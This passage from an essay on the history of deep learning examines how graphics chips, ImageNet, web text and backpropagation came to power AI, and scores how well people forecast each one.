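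Nvidia's share price around the time of AlexNet is more informative, because investors by then had some news about deep learning to react to. Each 10-K gives the market value of the shares that outsiders held the previous July. It was $7.98 billion in July 2012, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2013), and $7.82 billion a year later, nine months after AlexNet's win. Nvidia's share buybacks lowered the total, but even allowing for them there was no jump. By July 2014 the market value was $9.38 billion. People who worked on AI understood the result more quickly than Nvidia's shareholders did. Google took only months to pay $44 million for a company that consisted of Hinton and his two students.

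Huang reported in April 2013 that people had downloaded CUDA 1.7 million times in all, and the latest version about once a minute since its release the previous year. That rate is about 526,000 a year, nearly twice the average since 2007. So interest had recovered by the time of AlexNet or soon after, which fits Witt's account of a three-year decline. Huang linked the numbers to university teaching and scientific computing. Some of the new users were presumably training neural networks, but the download count doesn't show how people used the software.

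Hinton saw the use for CUDA earlier than most. In 2009 his group used it to train a speech-recognition network, and the quality of the results surprised him. After presenting them at a conference, he wrote to Nvidia that he had just told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy its cards, and he asked for a free one. Hinton told Witt that Nvidia refused.

This anecdote is weak evidence about Nvidia. Hinton was recalling an email from fourteen years earlier, and whoever answered it could refuse a professor a free card without having a view on the future of AI. The anecdote is better evidence about Hinton, who was publicly telling his field to buy graphics cards three years before AlexNet.

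### What other researchers believed

By the late 2000s, few researchers expected much from neural networks, so few had reason to expect much from training them on graphics cards. Understanding AI's history reports that its writer took a course on AI at Princeton in the fall of 2008 and left with the impression that neural networks "had become a backwater". The winners of the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, a rival method. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, recalls that most of her colleagues thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

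Only a handful of people argued in print for GPUs: Oh and Jung in Seoul, the Microsoft researchers, Raina and colleagues at Stanford, and Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland. They published speed-ups, but their papers seem to have persuaded few people outside the small group already working on neural networks.

Even people who had seen the benefit of GPUs at first hand did not always choose them. Andrew Ng co-wrote the 2009 Stanford paper, but three years later, as Peddie recounts, he helped run Google's experiment with 10 million images, which used CPUs. Google already owned the machines, which may have been a good reason to use them. Still, one of the best-informed people in the field, at one of the richest companies in the world, did not treat graphics cards as indispensable in 2012.

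People who studied graphics chips for a living did not foresee their use in AI either. Peddie's firm has followed the industry for decades, and he dates its first article specifically about AI to 2014, the year of Huang's announcement. He writes that "nobody planned the sequence" of steps from graphics to AI.

### A study that depends on surprise

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) uses a method that works only if the rise of deep learning took people by surprise. It examines whether deep learning concentrated AI research in large companies and elite universities, which can afford more computing power. The study covers 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were about AI, and the study treats the other 47 as unaffected by deep learning.

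Simply comparing AI conferences before and after 2012 would not answer the question, since companies might have published more anyway. Ahmed and Wahed therefore estimated how many papers each group would have published at each AI conference if 2012 had never happened. Their model for that imaginary world, slightly simplified, is

*Y*ᵢₜ = *βx*ᵢₜ + *λ*ᵢ*f*ₜ + *α*ᵢ + *η*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

*Y*ᵢₜ is the number of papers from, say, large technology firms at conference *i* in year *t*, and *x*ᵢₜ is the total number of papers there. The term *α*ᵢ allows for conferences that firms always favor, and *η*ₜ for years in which they publish more at every conference. The hidden trends *f*ₜ affect all of computer science, and *λ*ᵢ measures how strongly conference *i* follows them. The method estimates the trends from the 47 other conferences and each AI conference's *λ*ᵢ from the years before 2012, then projects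 the firms' paper counts at the AI conferences forward. The estimated effect is the difference between the real count and the projection.

By this measure, 46 large technology firms published about 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they would have otherwise. Their average across all the conferences was 23. The world's top 50 universities published about 40 more, while universities ranked 201–300 published about 14 fewer and those ranked 301–500 about 6 fewer.

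Ahmed and Wahed project from the years before 2012, so their estimate is reliable only if firms neither foresaw that year's breakthrough nor brought it about. Suppose firms would publish 20 papers a year at some conference without deep learning and 60 with it. If they respond only after 2012, the model projects 20 and finds the correct effect of 40. But if they see deep learning coming and have already raised their output to 35 by 2011, the model projects at least 35 and finds an effect of at most 25. And if large firms had brought about the breakthrough as part of a plan to expand in AI, that plan would explain both the breakthrough and the extra papers.

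Some of Ahmed and Wahed's evidence that nobody expected GPUs to matter is weak. They quote Raina and colleagues' remark in 2009 that deep learning models were "too slow for large-scale applications", but Raina and colleagues went on to tackle that problem with a graphics card, and theirs was one of the main papers to recommend GPUs. Ahmed and Wahed also mention that AlexNet's success surprised Krizhevsky, but he used the word "surreal" to describe how quickly offers to buy the team's company arrived. Their quotation from the ImageNet organizers, who called the result an "unexpected outcome", is more relevant.

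Their best evidence is a placebo test. They pretended that the breakthrough had happened in 2009 and projected large firms' output from there. If the firms had been preparing for deep learning, their output between 2009 and 2012 should have exceeded the projection. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.342). Tests that moved the date by two and four years gave similar results.

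The placebo test is reassuring but could easily have missed a small effect. Ahmed and Wahed found that even the real breakthrough had a much smaller effect from 2012 to 2014 than later, and according to an OpenAI analysis they cite, training on GPUs was uncommon until 2014. If the breakthrough took years to show up clearly in the number of papers, a few firms preparing for it in 2010 would probably not show up at all. Firms can also prepare by hiring people and buying hardware, which a count of conference papers doesn't measure.

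The assumption probably survives the earlier papers on GPUs, because the design requires less than the word "unanticipated" suggests. It still works if a few researchers in Seoul, Redmond and Stanford knew exactly what a graphics card could do. It fails only if whole groups of companies and universities had changed how much they published on AI as a result, and there is no sign of that. Ahmed and Wahed themselves write that researchers repurposed GPUs for AI in the late 2000s. They claim that the scientific community did not anticipate the "widespread use and impact" of GPUs, which is mainly a claim about scale, so their paper doesn't show that the use itself was unanticipated.

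### Several groups had the same idea

The earlier papers are also the best evidence that the use was foreseeable. The Microsoft and Seoul groups had the idea by the start of 2004, groups at Stanford and Toronto were training networks with CUDA by 2009, and the Swiss group published in 2010. An idea that this many people reached within seven years is unlikely to have taken rare luck or genius, and without any one of them, the others would still have reached it. The AlexNet breakthrough, too, would probably have come only a year or two later without the Toronto group, because the Swiss group was already setting image-recognition records with convolutional networks on GPUs in 2011.

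The groups were not entirely independent. Buck had ties to Stanford, the Microsoft researchers and Nvidia, so some of these discoveries may share a source. The researchers of 2009 and 2010 could also have read the earlier papers. But the Seoul and Microsoft work came too close together for either group to have copied the other's publication, and even two independent discoveries in a month are a lot.

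All these researchers were working with chips they could buy in a shop. Noticing what an existing product could do is easier than predicting in 1999, when a graphics chip could not run a program at all, that its descendants would train neural networks. The dates fit this, since both of the earliest groups had the idea within about three years of the first programmable shaders. The argument therefore supports only the claim that a forecaster could have expected someone to find the use soon after the hardware allowed it. The forecaster would still have needed to foresee the hardware.

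A more damaging reply is that people can find a use for a chip without foreseeing how much that use will matter. Steinkraus and colleagues recommended graphics cards as a cheap way to train networks a little over three times as fast as their CPU did, and Raina and colleagues hoped for networks of 100 million weights. Both claims were sensible and modest, and neither implied that neural networks would one day matter more to Nvidia than games.

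Anyone who did expect that could have profited by buying Nvidia shares. Investors valued the company at less than $10 billion in 2012 and at more than $3 trillion by 2024, an increase of over 300 times. If many investors had foreseen even a small part of this, they would have bid up the price long before 2012. Hinton, who had better grounds for optimism than almost anyone, asked the company for a card, though shares would have been worth far more.

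The reply also has limits, because most planners don't need to predict a three-hundredfold rise. A university department deciding in 2009 whether to buy ten graphics cards needed only to believe the published speed-ups, and would have been right to. But the size of the rise is most of what matters for a forecast of AI progress, and the people who found this use for graphics chips gave almost no guidance on it.

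### Scoring the forecasts

On the use, graphics chips pass clearly. Researchers described training neural networks on them nearly nine years before AlexNet, and gave detailed instructions.

Early expectations for graphics chips fail on timing, though less badly than those for the microwave oven. Nobody seems to have promised results decades too early, and Hinton's advice in 2009 to buy graphics cards was well timed. But he was recommending a tool to colleagues, not predicting that it would transform the field within three years, and none of the early papers gave a year for such a change.

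They also got the scale wrong. Nvidia's first public estimate of roughly the right scale came eighteen months after AlexNet, when Huang spoke of "millions of our GPUs". Even then, he was thinking mainly of image search, speech and product recommendations.

The test of whether anyone could have picked out the right forecaster is the closest call. Huang had the money and the platform, but was more excited about phones. Hinton was right, but he had been promoting neural networks since the 1980s, and for most of that time his doubters had the stronger argument. An outsider in 2009 would have had trouble telling that this had changed. Published results were a better guide than reputations. By the end of 2011 anyone could check that networks trained on GPUs held several image-recognition records, and an outsider who followed those contests had about a year's warning. A year is too short for the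 case to pass the test, and Nvidia's shareholders did not make full use of it.

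## Photographs, crowd labour and web text as training data

AlexNet had 60 million weights, so it needed a large set of training pictures. A network that size can memorize a small collection and then do badly on new pictures. Caltech 101, a standard collection in the mid-2000s, had about 9,000 pictures, or one for every 6,700 of AlexNet's weights. The ImageNet contest provided about 1.4 million, or one for every 43 weights.

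### Building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li made Caltech 101 during her doctorate and noticed that recognition programs did better when they trained on larger and more varied collections. According to Understanding AI, she had also come across an estimate that the average person recognizes about 30,000 kinds of object. When she became a professor at Princeton in January 2007, she set out to collect pictures of all of them.

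Li took her list of objects from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and links each group to broader and narrower ones, so that "whippet" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". Psychologists at Princeton had begun it in the 1980s to study how people store words in memory. Li removed the verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 kinds of thing that someone could photograph.

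People had already put the photographs online for their own reasons. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), the paper presenting the collection by Li's team, mentions more than 3 billion on the photo-sharing site Flickr alone. The team gathered candidates from image search engines, using each category's synonyms in English and then in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Because only about 10% of search results showed the right thing, the team collected over 10,000 candidates per category, hoping to keep 500 to 1,000, and needed people to check them.

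Li first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that the work would take more than 18 years. Then she heard about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay strangers to do small tasks. Amazon had built it to have people find duplicate product pages that its software missed, and opened it to outside customers in 2005. With Mechanical Turk, the team finished in about two years.

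The finished collection had 14 million images. Understanding AI reports that the lab paid three people to look at each one, which makes 42 million judgments, or about 57,500 a day for two years. If only one candidate in ten was right, workers also rejected about 126 million images. A single look at each of those would bring the total to 168 million judgments, or 230,000 a day. If a judgment took two seconds, one person working full time would have needed about 47 years. Mechanical Turk let Li hire as many people as she could afford and pay them only while there was work.

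Three checks must have been an average, because Deng and colleagues varied the number by category. They first asked at least ten workers to vote on a sample of pictures from a category, and used the results to estimate how reliable each pattern of votes was. Three votes in favor and none against made it 99% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 90% likely that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until the probability that it belonged in the category passed a set level. A separate group of people checked 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correct.

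Holiday photographs and a database for studying memory were clearly exaptations, since they acquired a new function. Mechanical Turk hardly was, since Amazon already offered it as a way to hire people for small tasks, and other researchers had used it to label pictures by 2008. ImageNet was not an exaptation, because Li's team built it to train and test recognition programs, and their paper lists both uses.

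### "Way too far"

A few months into the project, a mentor told Li, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." The mentor said the trick was to "grow with your field" and not to leap far ahead of it. Other colleagues doubted that existing algorithms could benefit from so many pictures.

The doubters were largely right about those algorithms. Li presented ImageNet at a 2009 conference as a poster, not a lecture. To attract interest, she turned part of the collection into a contest. Eleven teams entered in 2010, and the winner was, in her words, "only a slight improvement" on existing work. Fewer entered in 2011, and that year's winner barely beat the previous one. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet "was too much for most algorithms to handle". In 2012 AlexNet showed that a large neural network could handle it.

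By 2011, ImageNet had done very little for computer vision. It became valuable when other people trained neural networks on it, which Li's team had not been preparing for. Their 2009 paper tested programs that label a picture by finding similar ones, and others that combine many simple rules, but no neural networks. It did find that recognition got worse when they cut each category to 100 pictures, which suggested that more data would help.

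Li overstated the case, even for her own field, when she said much later that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". Torralba, Fergus and Freeman had described a collection of 80 million pictures from the web in 2008, and Deng and colleagues compare ImageNet with it. Those pictures were only 32 pixels square, and at most a quarter of them matched their labels, so they were much less useful for training. But if Li had taken her mentor's advice, someone would probably have cleaned up such a collection within a few years.

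### Text that comes with its own answers

Language models train on billions of examples, far too many to pay people to check each one. A language model is a network that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more likely. The writer of the text has already supplied the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. "The cat sat on the mat" contains five examples: after "The" the answer is "cat", after "The cat" it is "sat", and so on.

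Models in practice work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability that a model gives to a whole text *s*₁ … *s*ₙ is the product of its predictions:

*p*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) = *p*(*s*₁) × *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

Training makes this product as large as possible for real text. In practice, programmers minimize the average of −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave the right token. A token adds 0.69 to the sum if *p* was one half and 4.6 if it was one hundredth. The same average on text the model has not seen is its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts.

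Radford, Wu and colleagues presented OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) and gave a reason why predicting the next word might teach a model other tasks. People on the web constantly demonstrate tasks without meaning to. For example, an article may quote a remark in French and then give the English, which a model can predict much better if it can translate. They guessed that a large enough model would learn such tasks in order to predict better. GPT-2 answered questions about a passage as well as three of the four systems they compared it with, without using any of the more than 127,000 worked examples those systems had learned from.

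### Reddit votes and a free copy of the web

Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away, was the obvious source of the text. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, had sold a company to Google and worked there until 2007. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) quotes Elbaz's fear that Google's store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". In *Announcing Common Crawl*, Spivack recalls joining the board to create an open search index that start-ups and researchers could build on.

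MIT Technology Review's *A Free Database of the Entire Web May Spawn the Next Google* (2013) describes how people were using Common Crawl's 5 billion web pages. A programmer could start work for about $25. One company had used the data to build a search engine for finding copies of an image, and a contest winner had used it to gauge public opinion of new laws. Baack concludes from interviews with Common Crawl's staff that AI training data was never central to their mission. But the mission was broad, and an early Common Crawl post offered the data for "scientific research, technological advancement, and business innovation". Training language models on it was a new use, but fairly close to what the founder intended.

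Common Crawl also contained many pages that Radford and colleagues found unintelligible, so they made their own collection, WebText, using Reddit, a site where people post links and vote on one another's posts. They took every page linked in a post with a score of at least 3. This gave them 45 million links and, after cleaning, about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They left out Wikipedia because many tests of language models draw on it.

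*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) gives the size of WebText as 40 gigabytes but doesn't count its tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports 22.9 billion tokens for a 96-gigabyte extended version. At the same ratio, the original had about 9.5 billion tokens, nearly 700 times the number of images in ImageNet. Each token serves as the correct answer when a model predicts it from the text before it, so no one had to label the data.

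Reddit users' votes are a purer case of exaptation than Common Crawl, because the users were deciding what other users should see and had no idea they were choosing training data. The votes are a crude measure of quality. Radford and colleagues admit that a good score might only mean that a link was funny, and Baack objects that Reddit's users are too much alike and include many members of toxic communities. The votes also affected training data beyond WebText. The research group EleutherAI trained a program to recognize pages like those that Reddit users had upvoted, then used it to decide which parts of Common Crawl to keep.

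OpenAI went back to Common Crawl for GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and needed more text than Reddit could supply. It started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from 2016 to 2019, kept pages that resembled collections it trusted, and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). It then added an enlarged WebText, two collections of books and, this time, Wikipedia. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in all.

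| Source | Tokens collected | Share of collection | Share of training | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

Baack writes that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl. That is true of the text OpenAI collected, but only 60% of what the model read came from there, because Brown and colleagues showed it the sources they trusted more often. GPT-3 read Wikipedia more than three times and never saw over half of the filtered Common Crawl. (The figures for WebText2 don't quite agree. A 22% share of 300 billion tokens is 66 billion, which is about three and a half readings, not 2.9.)

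GPT-3 would probably have been possible without Common Crawl, contrary to what Baack writes, because a company as rich as OpenAI could have built its own crawler. Google, Microsoft and Meta run their own, and OpenAI later built one too. Without Common Crawl, GPT-3 might still have come later and cost more. Smaller groups did not have the option of building a crawler. According to Common Crawl, at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 trained on filtered versions of its data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) still describes Common Crawl as central to most AI training.

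### Two early arguments for more data

Language researchers were arguing for more data well before ImageNet. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) came out of an effort to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Most researchers compared learning methods on a million words of text or less. Banko and Brill tried four simple methods on up to a billion words, and all four were still becoming more accurate at a billion. Every tenfold increase in text improved accuracy by roughly the same amount. They suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided money and time between algorithms and data.

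Banko and Brill could use so much text because nobody had to label it. A program can hide the word "than" in a newspaper sentence and use the original word as the correct answer. Next-word prediction gets its answers the same way, but the program chooses from the whole vocabulary instead of two or three words. But Banko and Brill saw these ready-made answers as a lucky feature of their task, and wrote that very few problems had them on this scale.

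For other problems, they tested a way to use unlabeled text. They trained ten versions of a program on a million words with the answers supplied, had all ten label more text, and added the cases on which all ten agreed to the training data. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words of extra text, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million. With the correct answers for the full billion words, it reached 98.8%. They therefore recommended that the field pay for more annotation. This was reasonable advice given the evidence, and Li did roughly the same for pictures, but it turned out to be the wrong direction for text.

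In 2009, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira came much closer in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. All three worked at Google, which in 2006 had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text. The text was unannotated and full of errors, but they thought its size more than made up for that. They told researchers to use the data that existed instead of "hoping for annotated data that isn't available", and to choose methods that could learn from unlabeled text. They thought that, for some tasks, such a collection might hold everything a complete model needed, "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data".

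Halevy and colleagues' advice on how to learn from the data was mostly wrong. The language models they praised were huge tables of short phrases and their frequencies. They recommended memorizing phrases over looking for general rules, and warned that abstract representations with no counterpart in ordinary words were hard to learn and tended to lose information. They also advised against summarizing the data in a model with a fixed set of adjustable numbers, such as a neural network.

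This view was reasonable at the time, because tables of phrases worked well for translation and speech recognition. But such tables can't use much context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word sequences, and a trillion-word collection can contain at most 10¹² of them. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are good English. GPT-2 could process 1,024 tokens at once, and almost any passage that long is new, so a table would have no entry for it. A neural network can handle new passages by learning internal features that similar passages share, which are the kind of abstraction that Halevy and colleagues distrusted.

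The Noisy Channel's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), a blog post with the same title as the article, reported a week of commentary on it, some of it vitriolic. Norvig later advised Common Crawl. Its founder, Elbaz, told MIT Technology Review in 2013 that Google had trained its translation software on web text, and that this had put the company on the way to "the Star Trek translator". So by 2013 he was already thinking about training language software on pages like the ones he was collecting.

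### How much of the progress came from data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public text collection and a public recipe for building and training a model. They trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They could not compare pretraining losses because the models were trained on different text.

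Replacing the 2019 training text with the 2025 text let a model reach the same score with one-twelfth of the training compute. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut the compute by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, and if they multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold. A forecast based only on FLOP would have missed both gains, which forecasters usually count as algorithmic progress, meaning the fall over time in the compute needed for a given performance.

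The 2019 collection was a copy of WebText, filtered by Reddit votes. The 2025 collection was drawn from scrapes of the whole web, using a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Web text is another secondary adaptation, since people wrote the pages for one another and engineers later learned to process them for training.

The experiment was very small, however, with its largest runs using only 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as much (3 × 10²³ FLOP, at six FLOP per weight for each token). Small models gain a lot from careful selection because they have little capacity to spare for poor text, and Patel and Han think that large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also point out that much research on models went into making large training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured with small runs. Both points suggest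 that the twelvefold and 3.7-fold figures overstate the advantage of data at the scale of the leading models.

The small scale also hides a benefit of having more data. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model of 300 million weights can train on about 5.6 billion tokens, and the 2019 collection already had around 9 billion. The gain at that size must therefore come almost entirely from better text, and the comparison barely measures the benefit of the quantity that Common Crawl gave GPT-3. That quantity also has a limit, because people write new web pages much more slowly than laboratories have increased their training runs. Patel and Han did not test whether text written by models can make up the shortfall.

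### Scoring the pictures and the text

Li foresaw how her collection would be used more clearly than anyone in the history of graphics chips foresaw the use of theirs, because she built it for training recognition programs. She offered no date for a breakthrough, and the one schedule her team published, 50 million images within two years, was far too optimistic. The team hoped that ImageNet would become "a central resource" for vision research, which it did, but gave no hint that it would help turn the whole of AI toward neural networks. Until the autumn of 2012, an outsider had more reason to doubt her project than to back it. Caltech 101 had become a standard benchmark, and Microsoft and Google were funding her research, but her mentor had advised against the project and two contests had shown little progress.

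Web text also passes on use, because Halevy and colleagues recognised its value as training data in 2009, but it fails on date, because they gave none. They came fairly close on size, since they hoped it could yield complete models for certain tasks, but they didn't foresee that a single model would learn many tasks from the same text. Web text does best on the choice of forecaster. Norvig, a co-author, was Google's director of research, had seen the effect of more data first-hand and had argued for it publicly, so a planner had good reason to listen to him. A planner who followed all of the advice would have gathered the right text but used it to count phrases.

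## Backpropagation, a method that waited for hardware

Besides graphics cards and ImageNet's pictures, training AlexNet required a way to work out how each of its 60 million weights should change after every batch. Backpropagation, the method used, was already decades old. Engineers and mathematicians had devised it several times by 1970 for purposes unrelated to neural networks, and researchers had published it as a way to train networks by the early 1980s.

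### One training step with two weights

Consider a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. It multiplies the input *x* by a weight *w*₁ to get *h*, then multiplies *h* by a weight *w*₂ to get the output *y*. Suppose *x* is 2, *w*₁ is 0.5, *w*₂ is 3, and the correct output is 5.

The forward pass gives *h* = 0.5 × 2 = 1 and *y* = 3 × 1 = 3, which is too low. A common measure of error is half the squared difference, *E* = ½(*y* − 5)², which here is ½ × (−2)² = 2.

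The backward pass finds gradients. A number's gradient is the rate at which the error changes as that number increases. The gradient of the output *y* is *y* − 5 = −2, so a tiny increase in *y* reduces the error by about twice that amount. The other gradients follow from the chain rule of calculus. If *E* depends on *y*, and *y* depends on *w*₂, then the gradient of *w*₂ is the rate at which *E* changes with *y* times the rate at which *y* changes with *w*₂.

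| Number | Calculation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| *y* | *y* − 5 | −2 |
| *w*₂ | gradient of *y* × *h* = −2 × 1 | −2 |
| *h* | gradient of *y* × *w*₂ = −2 × 3 | −6 |
| *w*₁ | gradient of *h* × *x* = −6 × 2 | −12 |

Both weights have negative gradients, so both should increase. The update multiplies each gradient by a small number, such as 0.01, and subtracts the result from the weight. This raises *w*₂ to 3.02 and *w*₁ to 0.62. The output is then 3.74, and the error falls from 2 to 0.79.

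### Why working backwards is cheap

A more obvious way to find a gradient is to change each weight slightly and run the network again. Adding 0.001 to *w*₁ lowers the error from 2 to 1.988, a rate of about −12. This is the right answer, but the method takes an extra forward pass for every weight.

Backpropagation avoids this by reusing results. It used the −2 at the output for both *w*₂ and *h*, and in a larger network it would use the −6 for every weight that feeds into *h*. Each weight requires one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one for its own gradient and one to pass the error down a layer. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights there are.

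*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) reports timings for both methods on a formula for the energy of a mixed fluid. With 8 variables, nudging them one at a time took 7 times as long as calculating the formula once, and with 50 it took 29 times as long. Working backwards took about twice as long as a single calculation in both cases.

Training AlexNet by nudging each weight separately would have required 60 million forward passes per batch, while backpropagation requires as much computation as three. Training would have taken about 300,000 years instead of five and a half days. Nudging is not the best alternative to backpropagation, but the speedup over it is far larger than the speedup from using a graphics card.

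The method does use more memory, because the backward pass needs *x* and *h* again and the computer has to keep every intermediate result until then. People were also slow to learn how little time the method takes. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the optimization researcher Phil Wolfe, who in 1982 was still correcting a "common misconception" that gradients for *n* variables take *n* + 1 times as much computation as the function itself.

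### Rockets, rounding errors and Freud

Control engineers were probably the first to calculate gradients backwards. To plan a rocket's flight, they had to choose the thrust at every moment so that the rocket would reach the right place using the least fuel. The thrust at one moment affects the rocket's position at the next, so they started from the end of the flight and worked back. The layers of a neural network are linked in a similar way, since each layer's output affects the next layer's. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces the engineers' work to Kelley, Bryson and others in the early 1960s.

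Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, arrived at the method through a different problem in his 1970 master's thesis. A computer rounds the result of every step in a long calculation, and he wanted to know how much those small errors would change the final answer. To find out, he needed the gradient of one final number with respect to many intermediate ones, and training a network requires the same kind of gradient. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa didn't promote his method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and it attracted little attention until the late 1980s. He moved into AI a few years after his thesis, but to him that meant simulating transport systems.

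Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, did have neural networks in mind. The online history *backstory of backpropagation* quotes him saying he arrived at the method around 1971 by turning Freud's idea of psychic energy into equations. Networks at the time mostly used units that output either 0 or 1. A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change such an output, so the gradient is zero and nothing can be passed back. Werbos proposed smooth units instead. He took the idea to Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, who replied that everybody knew real neurons were all-or-nothing.

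Larry Ho, who sat on Werbos's committee, doubted that backpropagation would work, though he had co-written a 1969 control theory textbook that others later cited as one of its earliest sources. Werbos finally earned his doctorate in 1974 by using the method to forecast nationalism, and described its use in neural networks in a 1981 paper.

The psychologist David Rumelhart reinvented backpropagation in 1982, by his own account without having heard of Werbos. He started from a known rule for training a single layer and looked for a way to extend it to several. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made the method famous in their 1986 paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, and acknowledged that David Parker and Yann LeCun had found variants of it independently.

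The people who popularized backpropagation for training networks had reinvented it, so deep learning did not take it from rocket control or numerical analysis in the way that it took GPUs from games. Biologists would call this convergence, as with the wings of birds and bats, rather than exaptation. So many people invented backpropagation (Griewank adds chemical engineers, circuit designers and, in 1987, himself) that somebody was almost certain to find it.

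Deep learning did later reuse some earlier work on computing gradients automatically. In 1980 Bert Speelpenning wrote the first program that could automatically work out the gradients of another program, and engineers went on to use such tools for fluid dynamics and atmospheric science. According to Baydin and colleagues, machine learning researchers were largely unaware of this work and spent considerable effort deriving gradients by hand. AlexNet was built without general tools of this kind, which became common in deep learning only in the later 2010s, with software such as PyTorch.

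### Toy problems and lukewarm inventors

The networks in the 1986 paper were tiny. One learned to tell whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical, which took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. At six FLOP per weight for each pattern, that comes to about 9 million FLOP. Another learned the relationships in two family trees, which took roughly 570 million FLOP.

When Linnainmaa was a student, Helsinki's computer scientists took demanding computations to an IBM 7094 in Copenhagen. That machine could do about 100,000 FLOP per second, so it could have finished the symmetry problem in two minutes and the family trees in an hour and a half. Researchers could therefore have learned that backpropagation works on toy problems without waiting for better hardware, but they had to wait to find out whether it works on large ones.

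Even the inventors of backpropagation had doubts about it. When Rumelhart told Hinton about the method in 1982, Hinton objected that training would end in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change can improve even though much better sets exist. He concluded that it "wasn't really worth investigating" and spent over a year on a rival method, the Boltzmann machine. When that disappointed him, he asked his research group for volunteers to program backpropagation. They all refused, so he did it himself in a weekend. Rumelhart was no more enthusiastic than Hinton. In 1983 he prepared slides for two talks, one on backpropagation, but didn't give that one and gave the other instead.

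By 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues were more hopeful. They reported that their networks "very rarely" got stuck in poor local minima, and that a few extra connections usually provided a way around them. This hinted that bigger networks might be easier to train, but the evidence came from networks with a few hundred weights. They also noted that the method was easy to carry out "in parallel hardware".

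The enthusiasm that followed did not last. Hinton blamed support vector machines, which did better at recognizing handwritten digits, a task that had been a showcase for backpropagation. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes a 2018 interview in which he said the machine learning community "really lost interest".

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) blames the long delay mainly on computers. In her terms, an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had combined backpropagation with convolutional networks by 1989, but their CPUs were poor at the large matrix products such networks need.

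Several groups did build parallel computers. Hooker lists examples including the Connection Machine (1985), the Ring Array Processor (1989) and Japan's fifth-generation computer project, and writes that their designers favored the logic-based AI of the time. Later attempts, such as a 1991 analog neural network chip, suited neural networks better but needed custom silicon, so each new version was very expensive. None of these machines had a consumer market to fund a successor, and ordinary chips were improving so fast that they soon overtook specialized ones. The company behind the Connection Machine went bankrupt after its military research funding ran out.

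Hooker seems to be wrong about the Ring Array Processor. A group in Berkeley built it to train neural networks for speech recognition, so it was well suited to neural networks, yet it did not start a revolution. This weakens her point about design but strengthens her point about markets, because a suitable machine was not enough if only a few laboratories could have one.

A rough calculation also suggests that most of the delay had little to do with which ideas suited which chips. If AlexNet's two graphics cards averaged a third of their peak rate, its training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A good workstation of the late 1980s managed around a million FLOP per second and would have needed 16,000 years. By 2010, desktop CPUs were tens of thousands of times faster than that workstation, and a graphics card was about 15 times faster than those CPUs. Every method that ran on a CPU could use the first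 gain, so only the second depended on suiting the hardware, and it was equivalent to perhaps eight years of CPU progress. Hooker could fairly reply that a mass-produced parallel chip might have come much sooner if anyone had had a reason to make one.

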